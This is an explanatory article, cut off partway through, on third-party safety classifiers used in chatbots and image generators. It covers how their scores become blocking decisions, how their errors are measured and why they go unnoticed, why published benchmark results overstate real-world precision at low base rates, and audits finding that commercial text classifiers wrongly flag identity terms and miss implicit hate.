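# Third-party safety classifiers in AI products: hidden failures and how to test for them

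## What is a third-party safety classifier, and how does its score become a decision?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels content as allowed or harmful. Chatbots, image generators and social platforms run these models on what users type or upload, and often on what the product generates. Many of the organisations behind these products rent, download or get free access to a classifier built by someone else, which is called a third-party safety classifier. The organisation that builds or hosts the classifier is the supplier, and the one that puts it into a product is the deployer.

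The classifier's mistakes become the deployer's, because the product shows any harmful image the classifier misses and refuses any harmless question it flags. The software doesn't report a fault in either case.

### One request, two checks

Suppose a user asks Ideogram 4, a downloadable image generator, for a ginger cat in a wizard's hat. According to Ideogram's *Safety*, a document that accompanies the generator, the code first sends the prompt to a text moderation service run by Hive, a content moderation company. If Hive's classifier flags the prompt, the code rejects it and the generator never runs. Otherwise the generator makes the picture, and the code sends it to a second Hive service, which checks images. The user receives the picture only if it passes.

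The second check exists because a harmless prompt can still produce a picture the deployer would not want to show. A request for a beach scene, for example, may produce a nude figure. OpenAI's image product follows the same order. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* explains that the system can refuse a request before generation, a monitoring model then checks all text and images going into the generator, and the same monitor checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI built that monitor itself, whereas Ideogram's code depends on Hive.

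Each check produces a score, which developers then have to turn into a decision. The classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers, omni-moderation-latest, returns a yes-or-no flag and a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, from harassment to graphic violence. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. Whether to block that frame depends on the product, since a film archive would presumably allow it but a children's game would not.

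The deployer turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold, the score above which the product treats content as harmful. Many products need two thresholds. The product blocks content that scores above the higher one, allows content that scores below the lower one, and holds anything in between for a human reviewer. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic blocking decision.

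Microsoft grades content as safe, low, medium or high severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, its filter blocks text rated medium or higher and images rated low or higher, according to Microsoft's documentation for the models in its catalogue. Deployers can change these thresholds, and can have the filter annotate content instead of blocking it.

Choosing a threshold is hard because the supplier seldom explains what a given score means in practice. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asked whether a sexual-content score of 50% meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. Another participant replied that developers had to guess, because OpenAI's interface did not return the cutoff it used for its own yes-or-no flag.

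### Hosted services, guard models and image classifiers

A hosted classifier runs on the supplier's computers. The deployer sends content over the internet and gets scores back, but never receives the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). OpenAI's moderation service, Hive's services and Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* all work this way in late 2026. Amazon and Google also sell hosted text classifiers. Google's Jigsaw unit long offered a free one, Perspective, but has decided to close it.

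A deployer can download an open-weight classifier, run it on its own machines and keep it unchanged indefinitely. Most recent ones for text are guard models, which are language models that a supplier has adapted to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a written policy. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the task formally. The guard model takes a user's query, a list of harm categories and, optionally, the response to the query. It labels the query and any response "safe" or "unsafe", and names a category if either is unsafe. Well-known guard models include Meta's Llama Guard series, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard.

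A newer one is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, released in June 2026. NVIDIA made it by further training a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, on about 86,000 samples, and it accepts an image alongside the text. It outputs words rather than a numerical score. A deployer who wants an adjustable threshold has to extract a score, usually from the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe".

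Image classifiers can also be hosted or downloadable. An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier typically converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and computes a score from that list. More specialised classifiers are designed to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to classifiers from the nonprofit Thorn and to Google's Content Safety API, which ranks images by how urgently a person should review them. These tools are meant for new material. For images that authorities already know about, companies use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known fingerprints.

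Several image-generation companies, including Ideogram, disclose that they use outside filters. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators, combines its own filters with ones from Hive and Microsoft on its hosted service, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*. The company also supplies filters with the code for people who download FLUX.2 [dev], and its licence requires them to use filters or manual review. On an earlier model, Black Forest Labs did not let developers adjust or remove Hive's filters for CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery, though they could adjust others, such as the one for gore. A developer who builds an app on such a service therefore gets the classifier through the image-generation company rather than directly from its maker.

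Using another company's classifier is common but not universal. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes text filters and NSFW image classifiers that the company built in-house. OpenAI supplies a classifier to others and also reported, in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), that it runs Thorn's CSAM classifier on files that users upload.

### Why deployers borrow

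Price is the obvious reason to use a third-party classifier. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists what five hosted services charged. OpenAI's service and Perspective were free, and Amazon's cost $0.0001 per 100 characters, or about $100 for a million short comments. Human moderators cost far more, even though the outsourced workers who do much of this work earn as little as $1.80 an hour.

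A third-party classifier is also quick to set up. Ideogram's code needs only two access keys from Hive to turn on both checks. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that outside classifiers appeal to deployers because they are modular and easy to update. A team can change the filter without retraining the model behind it.

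The data is harder to replace. A classifier needs many examples of harmful content with reliable labels, and few companies have them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *ExpGuard* how much work this takes, even with heavy automation. They wanted a guard model that could recognise harmful requests phrased in financial, medical or legal jargon. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia, cut the list to 2,646 with the help of a language model and three human annotators, and had a language model write harmful and harmless prompts around each term. Three more language models then sorted the results into categories, and the team discarded any item on which no two agreed. The final dataset, which also drew on public collections, held 58,928 prompts. Domain experts still had to annotate the 2,275 test examples.

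Images also present human and legal obstacles. Labelling harmful pictures means looking at them, so NVIDIA told its annotators to skip very graphic images for their own protection. This probably left few of the worst images in the human-labelled data. Possessing or creating CSAM is illegal in the United States, and OpenAI notes that this rules out using even simulated material to test AI models. An ordinary company therefore cannot collect its own CSAM training examples or test a third-party classifier on real ones.

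### Measuring the errors

A classifier can flag harmless content or miss harmful content, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a deployer runs a classifier at two thresholds on 200 items that people have labelled, 100 as harmful and 100 as harmless.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Harmful items missed | 20 | 40 |
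| Harmless items flagged | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless items allowed | 90 | 98 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| Precision | 89% | 97% |
| F1 score | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a high FNR means under-moderation, which leaves users exposed to abuse, and a high FPR means over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech.

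Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. At the lower threshold, the classifier flags 90 items and 80 of them are harmful, so precision is 80/90, or 89%. Unlike the FPR and FNR, precision depends directly on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. The base rate in this example is 50%, far higher than it would be in most products.

The F1 score combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

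F1 = 2 × precision × share caught / (precision + share caught)

At the lower threshold this gives 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or 0.84. Suppliers of guard models often report F1, which is more informative than accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly. For example, on a set of test prompts called RTVLM, NVIDIA's model reached an accuracy of 74% but an F1 of only 0.38. These figures imply that harmful prompts correctly caught made up only about 8% of the set, while mistakes made up 26%. Most of the accuracy came from harmless prompts that the model correctly let through.

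F1 still describes a single threshold, and it gives no extra weight to the error a deployer most wants to avoid. In the table, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.5, but a deployer who mainly wants to avoid blocking innocent users might reasonably prefer 0.8.

AUC (the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful items caught against the FPR) doesn't depend on the choice of a single threshold. Pairing each of the 100 harmful items with each of the 100 harmless ones gives 10,000 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the harmful item has the higher score. If there are 9,000 such pairs, the AUC is 90%. Guessing would give 50%. A related measure averages precision over all thresholds, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports it by category for text. It ranges from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment, a difference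 that a single overall figure would hide.

Calibration is the agreement between a score and the observed frequency of harm. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 items that score 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, that it had calibrated this model's scores to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to a category. A good AUC does not guarantee calibration. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged because the items stay in the same order, but a deployer who blocks at 0.5 would then block almost nothing.

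### Why the failures are silent

When a moderation check cannot finish, OpenAI's interface returns an error instead of scores, and the deployer's code can catch it. A silent failure, by contrast, is a loss of accuracy with no error message or visible change in service. The classifier still returns a result for every request, on time and in the right format, but more of the results are wrong.

Even in a correct response, a score of 0 can mean either "nothing found" or "not checked". For example, OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in that category. The response also lists which input types each score applies to, but a deployer has to know to check that list.

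The deeper reason is that deployers rarely learn the true label. They discover a classifier's mistake only if somebody looks at the item and reports back. Users complain when a product blocks something harmless, but someone who asked for a harmful image and got it has little reason to report it. Human review often has the same gap. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that, in its child-safety work, its experts review content only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Reviewers who work this way can correct false positives, but they never see the harmful content that the classifier missed.

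The deployer can't settle the question from its own logs either. At the 0.5 threshold in the table, the log would show 90 items flagged and 110 allowed, with the 20 missed items unmarked among the 110. If the classifier got worse and missed 40 harmful items instead of 20, the log would show 70 flagged and 130 allowed. But an unchanged classifier would also flag about 70 items if users had sent 71 harmful ones that day instead of 100. The deployer could easily assume that users had sent fewer harmful items, and would have to read a sample of the allowed items to find out that the classifier had got worse.

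## Why can a classifier with good published results do badly in a deployer's own product?

A deployer who can't see a classifier's mistakes in its own logs may rely on published results, which depend on how the testers defined harm and how much harmful content they put in the test set. Most guard models reach an F1 above 80% on at least some public test sets, but a product's own rules may be quite different from the testers' definitions, and its traffic almost certainly contains a much smaller share of harmful content.

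### Different definitions of harm

Perspective, Jigsaw's hosted text classifier, scores comments for "toxicity". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hate speech attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion, and it can be polite, as when someone argues in measured prose that dark-skinned people are worth less. A deployer whose rules ban hate speech but allow swearing will therefore get wrong decisions from Perspective even when its toxicity scores are right.

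Perspective API's published definition of toxicity isn't a reliable guide to its scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. It points out that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, while Jigsaw's instructions to annotators accepted either. A deployer who relied on the public definition had reason to expect fewer flags than the classifier would give.

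Political incivility is a further step away from toxicity. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade, after running a classifier on all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009. The 2026 review lists it among the studies that used Perspective's toxicity score for a different concept without acknowledging the mismatch. The review also cites a 2025 test in which Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores on congressional tweets with human coders' judgements and found a best F1 of 0.33 at any threshold. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) had already found Perspective inadequate for news, using a collection that people had rated for civility.

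The 23% rise could still be real despite an F1 of 0.33, because a classifier whose errors stay the same from year to year can still reveal a trend. A deployer has a harder problem because it acts on each message separately, so every mistake affects its users. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped, because 0.33 was the best F1 at any threshold.

Guard models cover more kinds of harm than Perspective, but the supplier usually chooses which kinds. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested several guard models against the rules of their employer, the gaming platform Roblox. Their test set, RobloxGuard-Eval, contains 2,872 prompt-response pairs. Three policy experts labelled each pair, and a label counted only if two of them agreed. Roblox's rules cover hate speech and terrorism, but also profanity,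 political figures, requests for donations and attempts to send users to other platforms.

The table gives each model's F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval and on the responses in HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench | RobloxGuard-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 66.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 84.8% | 55.5% |
| BingoGuard | 86.4% | 25.9% |
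| NemoGuard | 78.6% | 23.6% |
| WildGuard | 86.2% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.9% | 3.5% |

The HarmBench scores give a deployer little reason to prefer one model to another. But on Roblox's rules, Llama Guard 3 must have missed nearly all the violations, which made up 31% of the pairs. Unfamiliar categories can't fully explain this, because about 45% of the violations were sexual or romantic content, terrorism, hate speech or illegal goods, which most guard models are supposed to catch. Roblox may set stricter limits within those categories. The team gives the example of dating content, which may be fine in a product for adults but not in one for under-18s.

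Roblox was also testing its own model, which had an advantage in the comparison. A language model had used Roblox's policy document to write prompts for about 174,000 of Roblox Guard's training examples. When the team retrained Roblox Guard without those examples, its F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval fell from 79.6% to 20.3%, about the level of the weaker outside models. The result is therefore good evidence that training on a deployer's own rules helps, but much weaker evidence that Roblox had built a better guard model in general. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a guard, still beat all five outside guard models.

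Some guard models let the deployer write its own policy into the prompt without retraining, but not all models adapt their output to it. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well guard models name the policy that a piece of content breaks. Across four test sets, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified content as safe or unsafe 79% of the time but named the correct category only 2% of the time. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, scored 82% and 0%. Both kept to their own fixed output formats whatever policy they received. ShieldGemma named the correct category 70% of the time, and the paper's own model did so 78% of the time. A product that shows a helpline number after a self-harm message and a warning after spam needs the correct category to choose between them.

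Classifiers can also do badly on specialised subjects. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assigned value to allow for risk, so someone asking how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with misrepresentation. Choi and colleagues tested hosted services and guard models on requests like this from finance, medicine and law. Perspective's F1 averaged 32% on six public sets of prompts but was 0.3% on these requests. OpenAI's moderation service fell from 37% to 0.5%, and Microsoft's from 48% to 14%. Perspective was almost bound to do badly because it scores things like insults, threats and profanity, and a polite request for help with fraud contains none of them.

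Jargon doesn't cause every general classifier to fail, though. WildGuard scored 84% on both the specialised and the public prompts. Choi and colleagues' model, ExpGuard, scored 93% on the specialised prompts, and still scored 85% when they retrained it without specialised examples.

The same language model wrote the specialised prompts for both training and testing, and experts checked the test labels only for finance, where members of the team had worked in banking. Some of the labels also depend on the deployer's point of view. One "harmful" prompt asks how to carry out arbitrage betting, or betting on every outcome with different bookmakers to guarantee a profit. The team concedes that this isn't always illegal, so a betting-advice site might reasonably count a flag on that prompt as a false positive.

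### Harmful content is rare

Even if a classifier defines harm the same way the deployer does, its precision can be far lower in the deployer's product than in published results, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful content than real traffic does.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how common hate speech was on Twitter on 21 September 2022. It used a random sample of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The figure was 0.5% in the United States, 0.2% in Kenya and 1.7% in India.

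In the 2025 audit of hosted services by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective had a false positive rate of 3.3% and a false negative rate of 20.9% on a balanced test set. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, a classifier with these rates would correctly flag about 79 and wrongly flag about 3. Its precision would be 79.1 / (79.1 + 3.3), or 96%.

Now suppose that the same classifier checks one million messages, of which 0.5% are harmful:

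- There are 5,000 harmful messages. The classifier catches 79.1% of them, or 3,955, and misses 1,045.
- There are 995,000 harmless messages. The classifier wrongly flags 3.3% of them, or 32,835.
- It flags 36,790 messages in total, so precision is 3,955 / 36,790, or about 11%.

The classifier still tells harmful from harmless messages just as well as before, but roughly nine out of ten flags are now wrong. If the product blocks automatically, most of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3.3% to about 0.4% while the classifier still caught as many harmful messages.

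The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, is:

precision = *b* × (1 − FNR) / [*b* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*) × FPR]

Applying it to other base rates gives these results per million messages:

| Base rate | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 395,500 | 16,500 | 96% | 0.87 |
| 1.7% | 13,447 | 32,439 | 29% | 0.43 |
| 0.5% | 3,955 | 32,835 | 11% | 0.19 |
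| 0.2% | 1,582 | 32,934 | 5% | 0.09 |

F1 falls along with precision, so a published F1 from a balanced test set is a poor guide to the F1 to expect in use. Accuracy is even more misleading because it rises, from 88% on the balanced set to 97% at a base rate of 0.5%. At that base rate, a filter that allowed everything would be 99.5% accurate.

The calculation assumes that the two error rates stay the same in the product, and they probably won't. Much everyday traffic is bland, so a classifier may wrongly flag a smaller share of it than of the harmless items in a test set, which researchers often choose because they are tricky. Rude messages raise the rate of wrong flags. The Twitter samples contained 2.5 to 19 times as many offensive but not hateful tweets as hateful ones, depending on the language. On average, these offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier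 ranked as most hateful in each sample.

Classifiers did poorly when tested on real tweets. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which covers all thresholds. The classifiers they tested averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short examples that researchers wrote to probe known weaknesses, 40% on academic collections of hate speech, and 9.4% on the random samples of tweets. Part of that drop comes from the same arithmetic as in the table, because a classifier that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the base rate, or about 0.7%. The classifiers did much better than chance on the tweets, but far worse than in their published results.

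The rest of the gap has more to do with what the research datasets contain. Political groups were among the most common targets in the real samples, and accounted for up to 66% of hate in German, but they get much less attention in research datasets. Classifiers did better in languages and countries where the research datasets covered the same targets as real hate speech (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data available had no significant relationship with performance. Both results are tentative because they compare only 12 languages and countries, but they give a deployer some reason to care more about what a training set covers than about its size.

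### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review. A score of 0.7 therefore means, at best, a 70% chance that content is toxic in traffic with the same even split. Developers often read it as a 70% chance that content in their own product is harmful, which is wrong for most products.

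The score can be converted to a different base rate. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on the even split. Of every 100 items that score exactly 0.7, 70 are toxic and 30 are not, so a toxic item is 70/30, or 2.33, times as likely as a non-toxic one to get that score. In traffic with a base rate of 0.5%, there are 5 toxic messages for every 995 others. Multiplying the 5 by 2.33 gives odds of about 11.7 to 995, so a message that scores 0.7 has about a 1.2% chance of being toxic. By the same calculation, a message would need to score 0.995 to be as likely toxic as not.

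A threshold of 0.7 also flags messages that score much higher, so precision over all flagged messages would be better than 1.2%. But nearly all the messages just above the threshold would be harmless, and a developer who read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance would not realize this. The 2026 review found that researchers often turned Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels at thresholds such as 0.7, frequently without reporting which threshold they had used. Evidence supported some published thresholds, but only for particular collections and tasks.

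A deployer who knows its base rate can use this conversion to get more realistic probabilities. But if the classifier scores some harmless messages as high as the most harmful ones, rescaling the scores won't separate them.

Two classifiers with similar published scores can perform very differently in a product that can tolerate very few wrong blocks. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) compared GuardReasoner with LeanGuard, a much smaller classifier that Na trained to output labels without reasoning. Their average F1 scores on public test sets were almost the same, at 82.05% for GuardReasoner and 82.90% for LeanGuard. When Na set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%.

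In the example of one million messages, each model would flag 9,950 harmless ones at that setting. LeanGuard would catch 2,240 of the 5,000 harmful messages, for a precision of 18%, while GuardReasoner would catch 505, for a precision of 5%. A deployer who had compared only the F1 scores would have expected the two models to perform about equally.

Na attributes the gap to GuardReasoner's scores bunching up near 0 and 1. When the model wrongly flags a harmless item, it tends to score it about as high as truly harmful items, so any threshold that lets the harmless item through also lets harmful ones through. The size of the gap may depend on how Na extracted the scores. Na used the probability of GuardReasoner's verdict word, and another method might rank items better. Na also built the winning model. Still, the comparison is a good reason to ask a supplier for the share of harmful content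 caught at a low false positive rate, as well as an average F1.

### The case for a general classifier

The Twitter results suggest that a general-purpose service can do better than a model built for the exact problem, at least for hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues compared Perspective with the most downloaded open-weight hate speech classifiers for each language, using Perspective's score for "identity attack", which is closer to hate speech than toxicity is. Perspective beat the best open-weight classifier in seven of the eight languages, often by a wide margin. Its average precision was 37.7% against 16% in French, and 34.1% against 11.6% in Spanish. German was the exception, by a tiny margin.

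The team attributes the difference to Jigsaw optimising Perspective for real traffic and unfamiliar text, whereas academic developers worked with academic datasets. Earlier comparisons on those datasets had ranked academic classifiers higher, so a deployer who followed the published rankings could have chosen the worse classifier.

A specialised classifier is worth having when it is built for the deployer's country and closely matches the deployer's policy. For Nigeria, an open-weight classifier built for the country reached an average precision of 30.9%, against 8.6% for Perspective. It closely matched the policy it was tested on, because Tonneau and colleagues had partly reused its developers' definition of hate speech and labelling instructions for their own annotators.

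So there is a decent case for starting with a general classifier, though Perspective itself closes on 31 December 2026. The case for letting one block content by itself is much weaker, because even with the best classifier for each language and country, no threshold gave both precision and a catch rate above 50%. The tests date from August 2024 and their language models were small, at about 8 billion parameters, so newer models may well do better.

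A classifier with low precision can still help decide what people should review first. If moderators had reviewed the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would have found 20–40% of the hate speech in most of the samples, compared with an expected 1% if they had picked tweets at random. To find more than 80%, they would have had to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English was 5.1 million a day.

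## Whose speech do borrowed text classifiers wrongly block, and what abuse do they miss?

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between the people who use a product. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of all harmless messages might flag 3% of everybody's. But if people mention being gay in 5% of those messages, it might instead flag 22% of that group and 2% of the rest.

Audits have repeatedly found that hosted text classifiers tend to flag harmless text that names certain minorities, repeats a slur to object to it, or uses African-American English. The classifiers also tend to miss abuse that contains no slurs or group names. Many of these errors come from how the classifiers learn.

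### How a group's name comes to look like abuse

A text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, including words that are common in abuse but not abusive themselves.

HateXplain, a public collection of labelled hate speech, shows how strong these associations can be. For their 2025 audit of hosted services, Hartmann and colleagues searched it for sentences containing neutral terms for minority groups, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "women". Annotators had labelled 85% of those sentences as hate speech, rising to 97% for terms referring to Muslims. A classifier could flag every sentence containing one of these terms for Muslims and be right 97% of the time on this data, but the same rule would almost always be wrong in a product where people ask about prayer times.

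Jigsaw found early on that its own classifiers scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic just for naming an identity, as Dixon, Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). Jigsaw later ran a public competition on the problem, and Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review describes this openness as rare for a commercial supplier.

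The same shortcut makes a classifier miss abuse. A classifier that relies on slurs and group names has few cues for detecting implicit hate speech, which belittles a group through stereotypes, jokes or euphemisms.

Dialect can mislead a classifier in a similar way. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues documented that academic classifiers disproportionately flag African-American English. If annotators mistake ordinary features of a dialect for rudeness, the classifier learns their mistake and applies it to everyone who writes that way. Jigsaw did not document the annotation for Perspective, so nobody outside Jigsaw can tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text caused the problem there.

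### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit is the most detailed test of whether these faults persist in commercial products. The team sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective between March and August 2024. It repeated the first two of its three experiments a few months later and got consistent results.

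The test items came from four English datasets, with hateful items making up roughly half of each. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with open abuse, and HateXplain contains short posts with open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts, many of them implicitly hateful. ToxiGen also focuses on implicit hate, but a language model wrote much of its text.

The first experiment measured error rates. The table compares ToxiGen, where most of the abuse is implicit, with HateXplain, where most of it is explicit.

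| Service | FPR, ToxiGen | FNR, ToxiGen | FPR, HateXplain | FNR, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 56.0% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

This table uses corrected ToxiGen figures for OpenAI, an FPR of 3.3% and an FNR of 56.0%. The audit prints 5.6% and 33.2%, but on a balanced set those rates would give an accuracy of about 81%, not the 70.3% it reports. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an earlier paper by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer on four of the services, prints 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't fit either. The corrected rates match both the reported accuracy and the reported F1, so the error is probably a misplaced decimal point.

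Every service missed a larger share of the hate in ToxiGen than in HateXplain, and wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless items in HateXplain. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless items in ToxiGen and 42.3% in HateXplain. Classifiers that react to crude words and slurs would produce this pattern, because such words are common in HateXplain even in posts that annotators considered harmless. The differences between datasets also mean that no single error rate describes any of these services.

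### What a better threshold could and couldn't fix

Perspective's accuracy on ToxiGen was only 61.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC was 82.9%, which means it usually scored hateful items higher than harmless ones, but most hateful items still fell below the threshold. OpenAI's service had a similar gap, with an accuracy of 70.3% and an AUC of 87.2%.

A lower threshold would have caught more hateful items, though the AUC alone doesn't determine how many more. As a rough estimate, if the scores of hateful and harmless items followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 82.9% would allow an accuracy of about 75%, with both error rates near 25%.

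That looks like a clear improvement on a balanced test set, but it could be far worse in a product. In the earlier example of one million messages, 0.5% of them harmful, Perspective's measured error rates mean it would catch 1,230 of the 5,000 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 12,000 harmless ones. If both error rates were 25%, it would catch 3,750 harmful messages and wrongly flag almost 249,000 harmless ones.

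Changing the threshold would have helped Google's service less. Its accuracy on ToxiGen was 62.7% and its AUC was 65.0%, so it often ranked harmless items above hateful ones.

### Which groups fared worst

To compare groups, the team used a version of AUC calculated on an equal mix of one group's items and items drawn from the whole dataset. The services generally did best on text about women. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored 90% for women but 75% for Black people, 73% for LGBTQIA+ people and 72% for Latino people. OpenAI's scores were more even, from 82% for women to 93% for disabled people.

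Google's results were the most extreme. Its service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 items about Jewish people as toxic. Only 200 of the items were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. A Jewish community forum that blocked whatever the service flagged would lose nearly everything its members wrote about themselves.

Google's service may over-flag partly because of how it organises its output. It returns scores for categories such as "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Politics", which describe topics as well as harms. A deployer who treated a high score in any category as a violation would block a lot of harmless text about Judaism or disability. The auditors tried to avoid this by selecting the categories that best matched each dataset. They wrote in 2024 that they couldn't entirely rule out an error of their own, but that Google's service still tended to over-flag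 when they changed the selection.

But most services often missed hate speech against disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular did badly on abuse of Asian and Latino people. The team suspects that the training data contained too few examples of abuse aimed at these groups, whereas other groups can suffer because their names appear in too much of the abusive text.

### Swapping and hiding words

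A fair classifier will still have a higher error rate for one group if the test items about that group happen to be harder. The second experiment avoided this problem by changing only the group. The team replaced a minority term in each sentence with its majority counterpart and compared the scores of the two versions. The experiment used 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight", in 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

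For example, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. Most such differences were small. The largest and most consistent differences affected LGBTQIA+ people. Every service gave the minority terms higher scores in both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to push a harmless sentence from 0.3 past a threshold of 0.5.

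The services sometimes gave minority groups lower scores. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, compared with 0.33 for "Being White is fun", and terms for Latino people usually scored lower than terms for white people. This fits the suspicion that the services were trained on too little abuse of these groups to associate their names with it. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Amazon's showed the most, against Muslims and Jews, although this bias disappeared in hateful sentences. Those usually score high whatever group they name, so a single word has less effect on the score.

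In the third experiment, the team used Shapley values to identify which words contributed to the mistakes. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are words and the result is the score. The method hides different combinations of words and measures how much the score changes, on average, when a given word is visible. This takes so many queries that the team ran it only on misclassified items from ToxiGen and HateXplain, and still needed more than a million.

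Words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" were a large part of why harmless items scored above the threshold. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential words or word groups were identity terms. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful items that the services missed. The team applied the method only to mistakes, so it can't show how often an identity term helps a classifier reach the right verdict. But together with the word swaps, the findings are good evidence that the services use group names as a sign of abuse.

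Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of the reasons they recorded for Microsoft's false positives, 20% for Amazon's, 18% for Google's and 15% for OpenAI's, but only 6% for Perspective's. Perspective's low share suggests that Jigsaw's work on identity terms had some effect, though nobody has shown this directly. Perspective's false positives more often involved slurs or profanity in text that wasn't hateful.

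Counter-speech, in which someone quotes or answers hateful remarks to oppose them, made up 6–9% of the reasons for each service's errors, and dialect made up 1–7%. These shares depend on what the datasets contain, so they are a poor guide to how often speakers of a dialect get blocked. A product with many African-American users would presumably see more dialect errors.

### Why two audits disagree about Google and OpenAI

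Another audit reached almost the opposite ranking. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI, Google and the AI company Clarifai, and found Google's service the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair.

They used comments from a Jigsaw dataset with labels for gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, and 1,147 political comments that they collected from Reddit and labelled as left- or right-leaning. Their main measure was demographic parity, which compares the share of comments that a classifier flags in each group:

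parity gap = | share flagged in group A − share flagged in group B |

A gap of 0 counts as perfectly fair, but this measure ignores whether the flags are correct. Suppose 40% of the comments about gay people in a dataset are abusive, and 20% of those about straight people. A classifier that flagged only the abusive comments, and all of them, would have a gap of 0.2, while one that flagged every comment would have a gap of 0.

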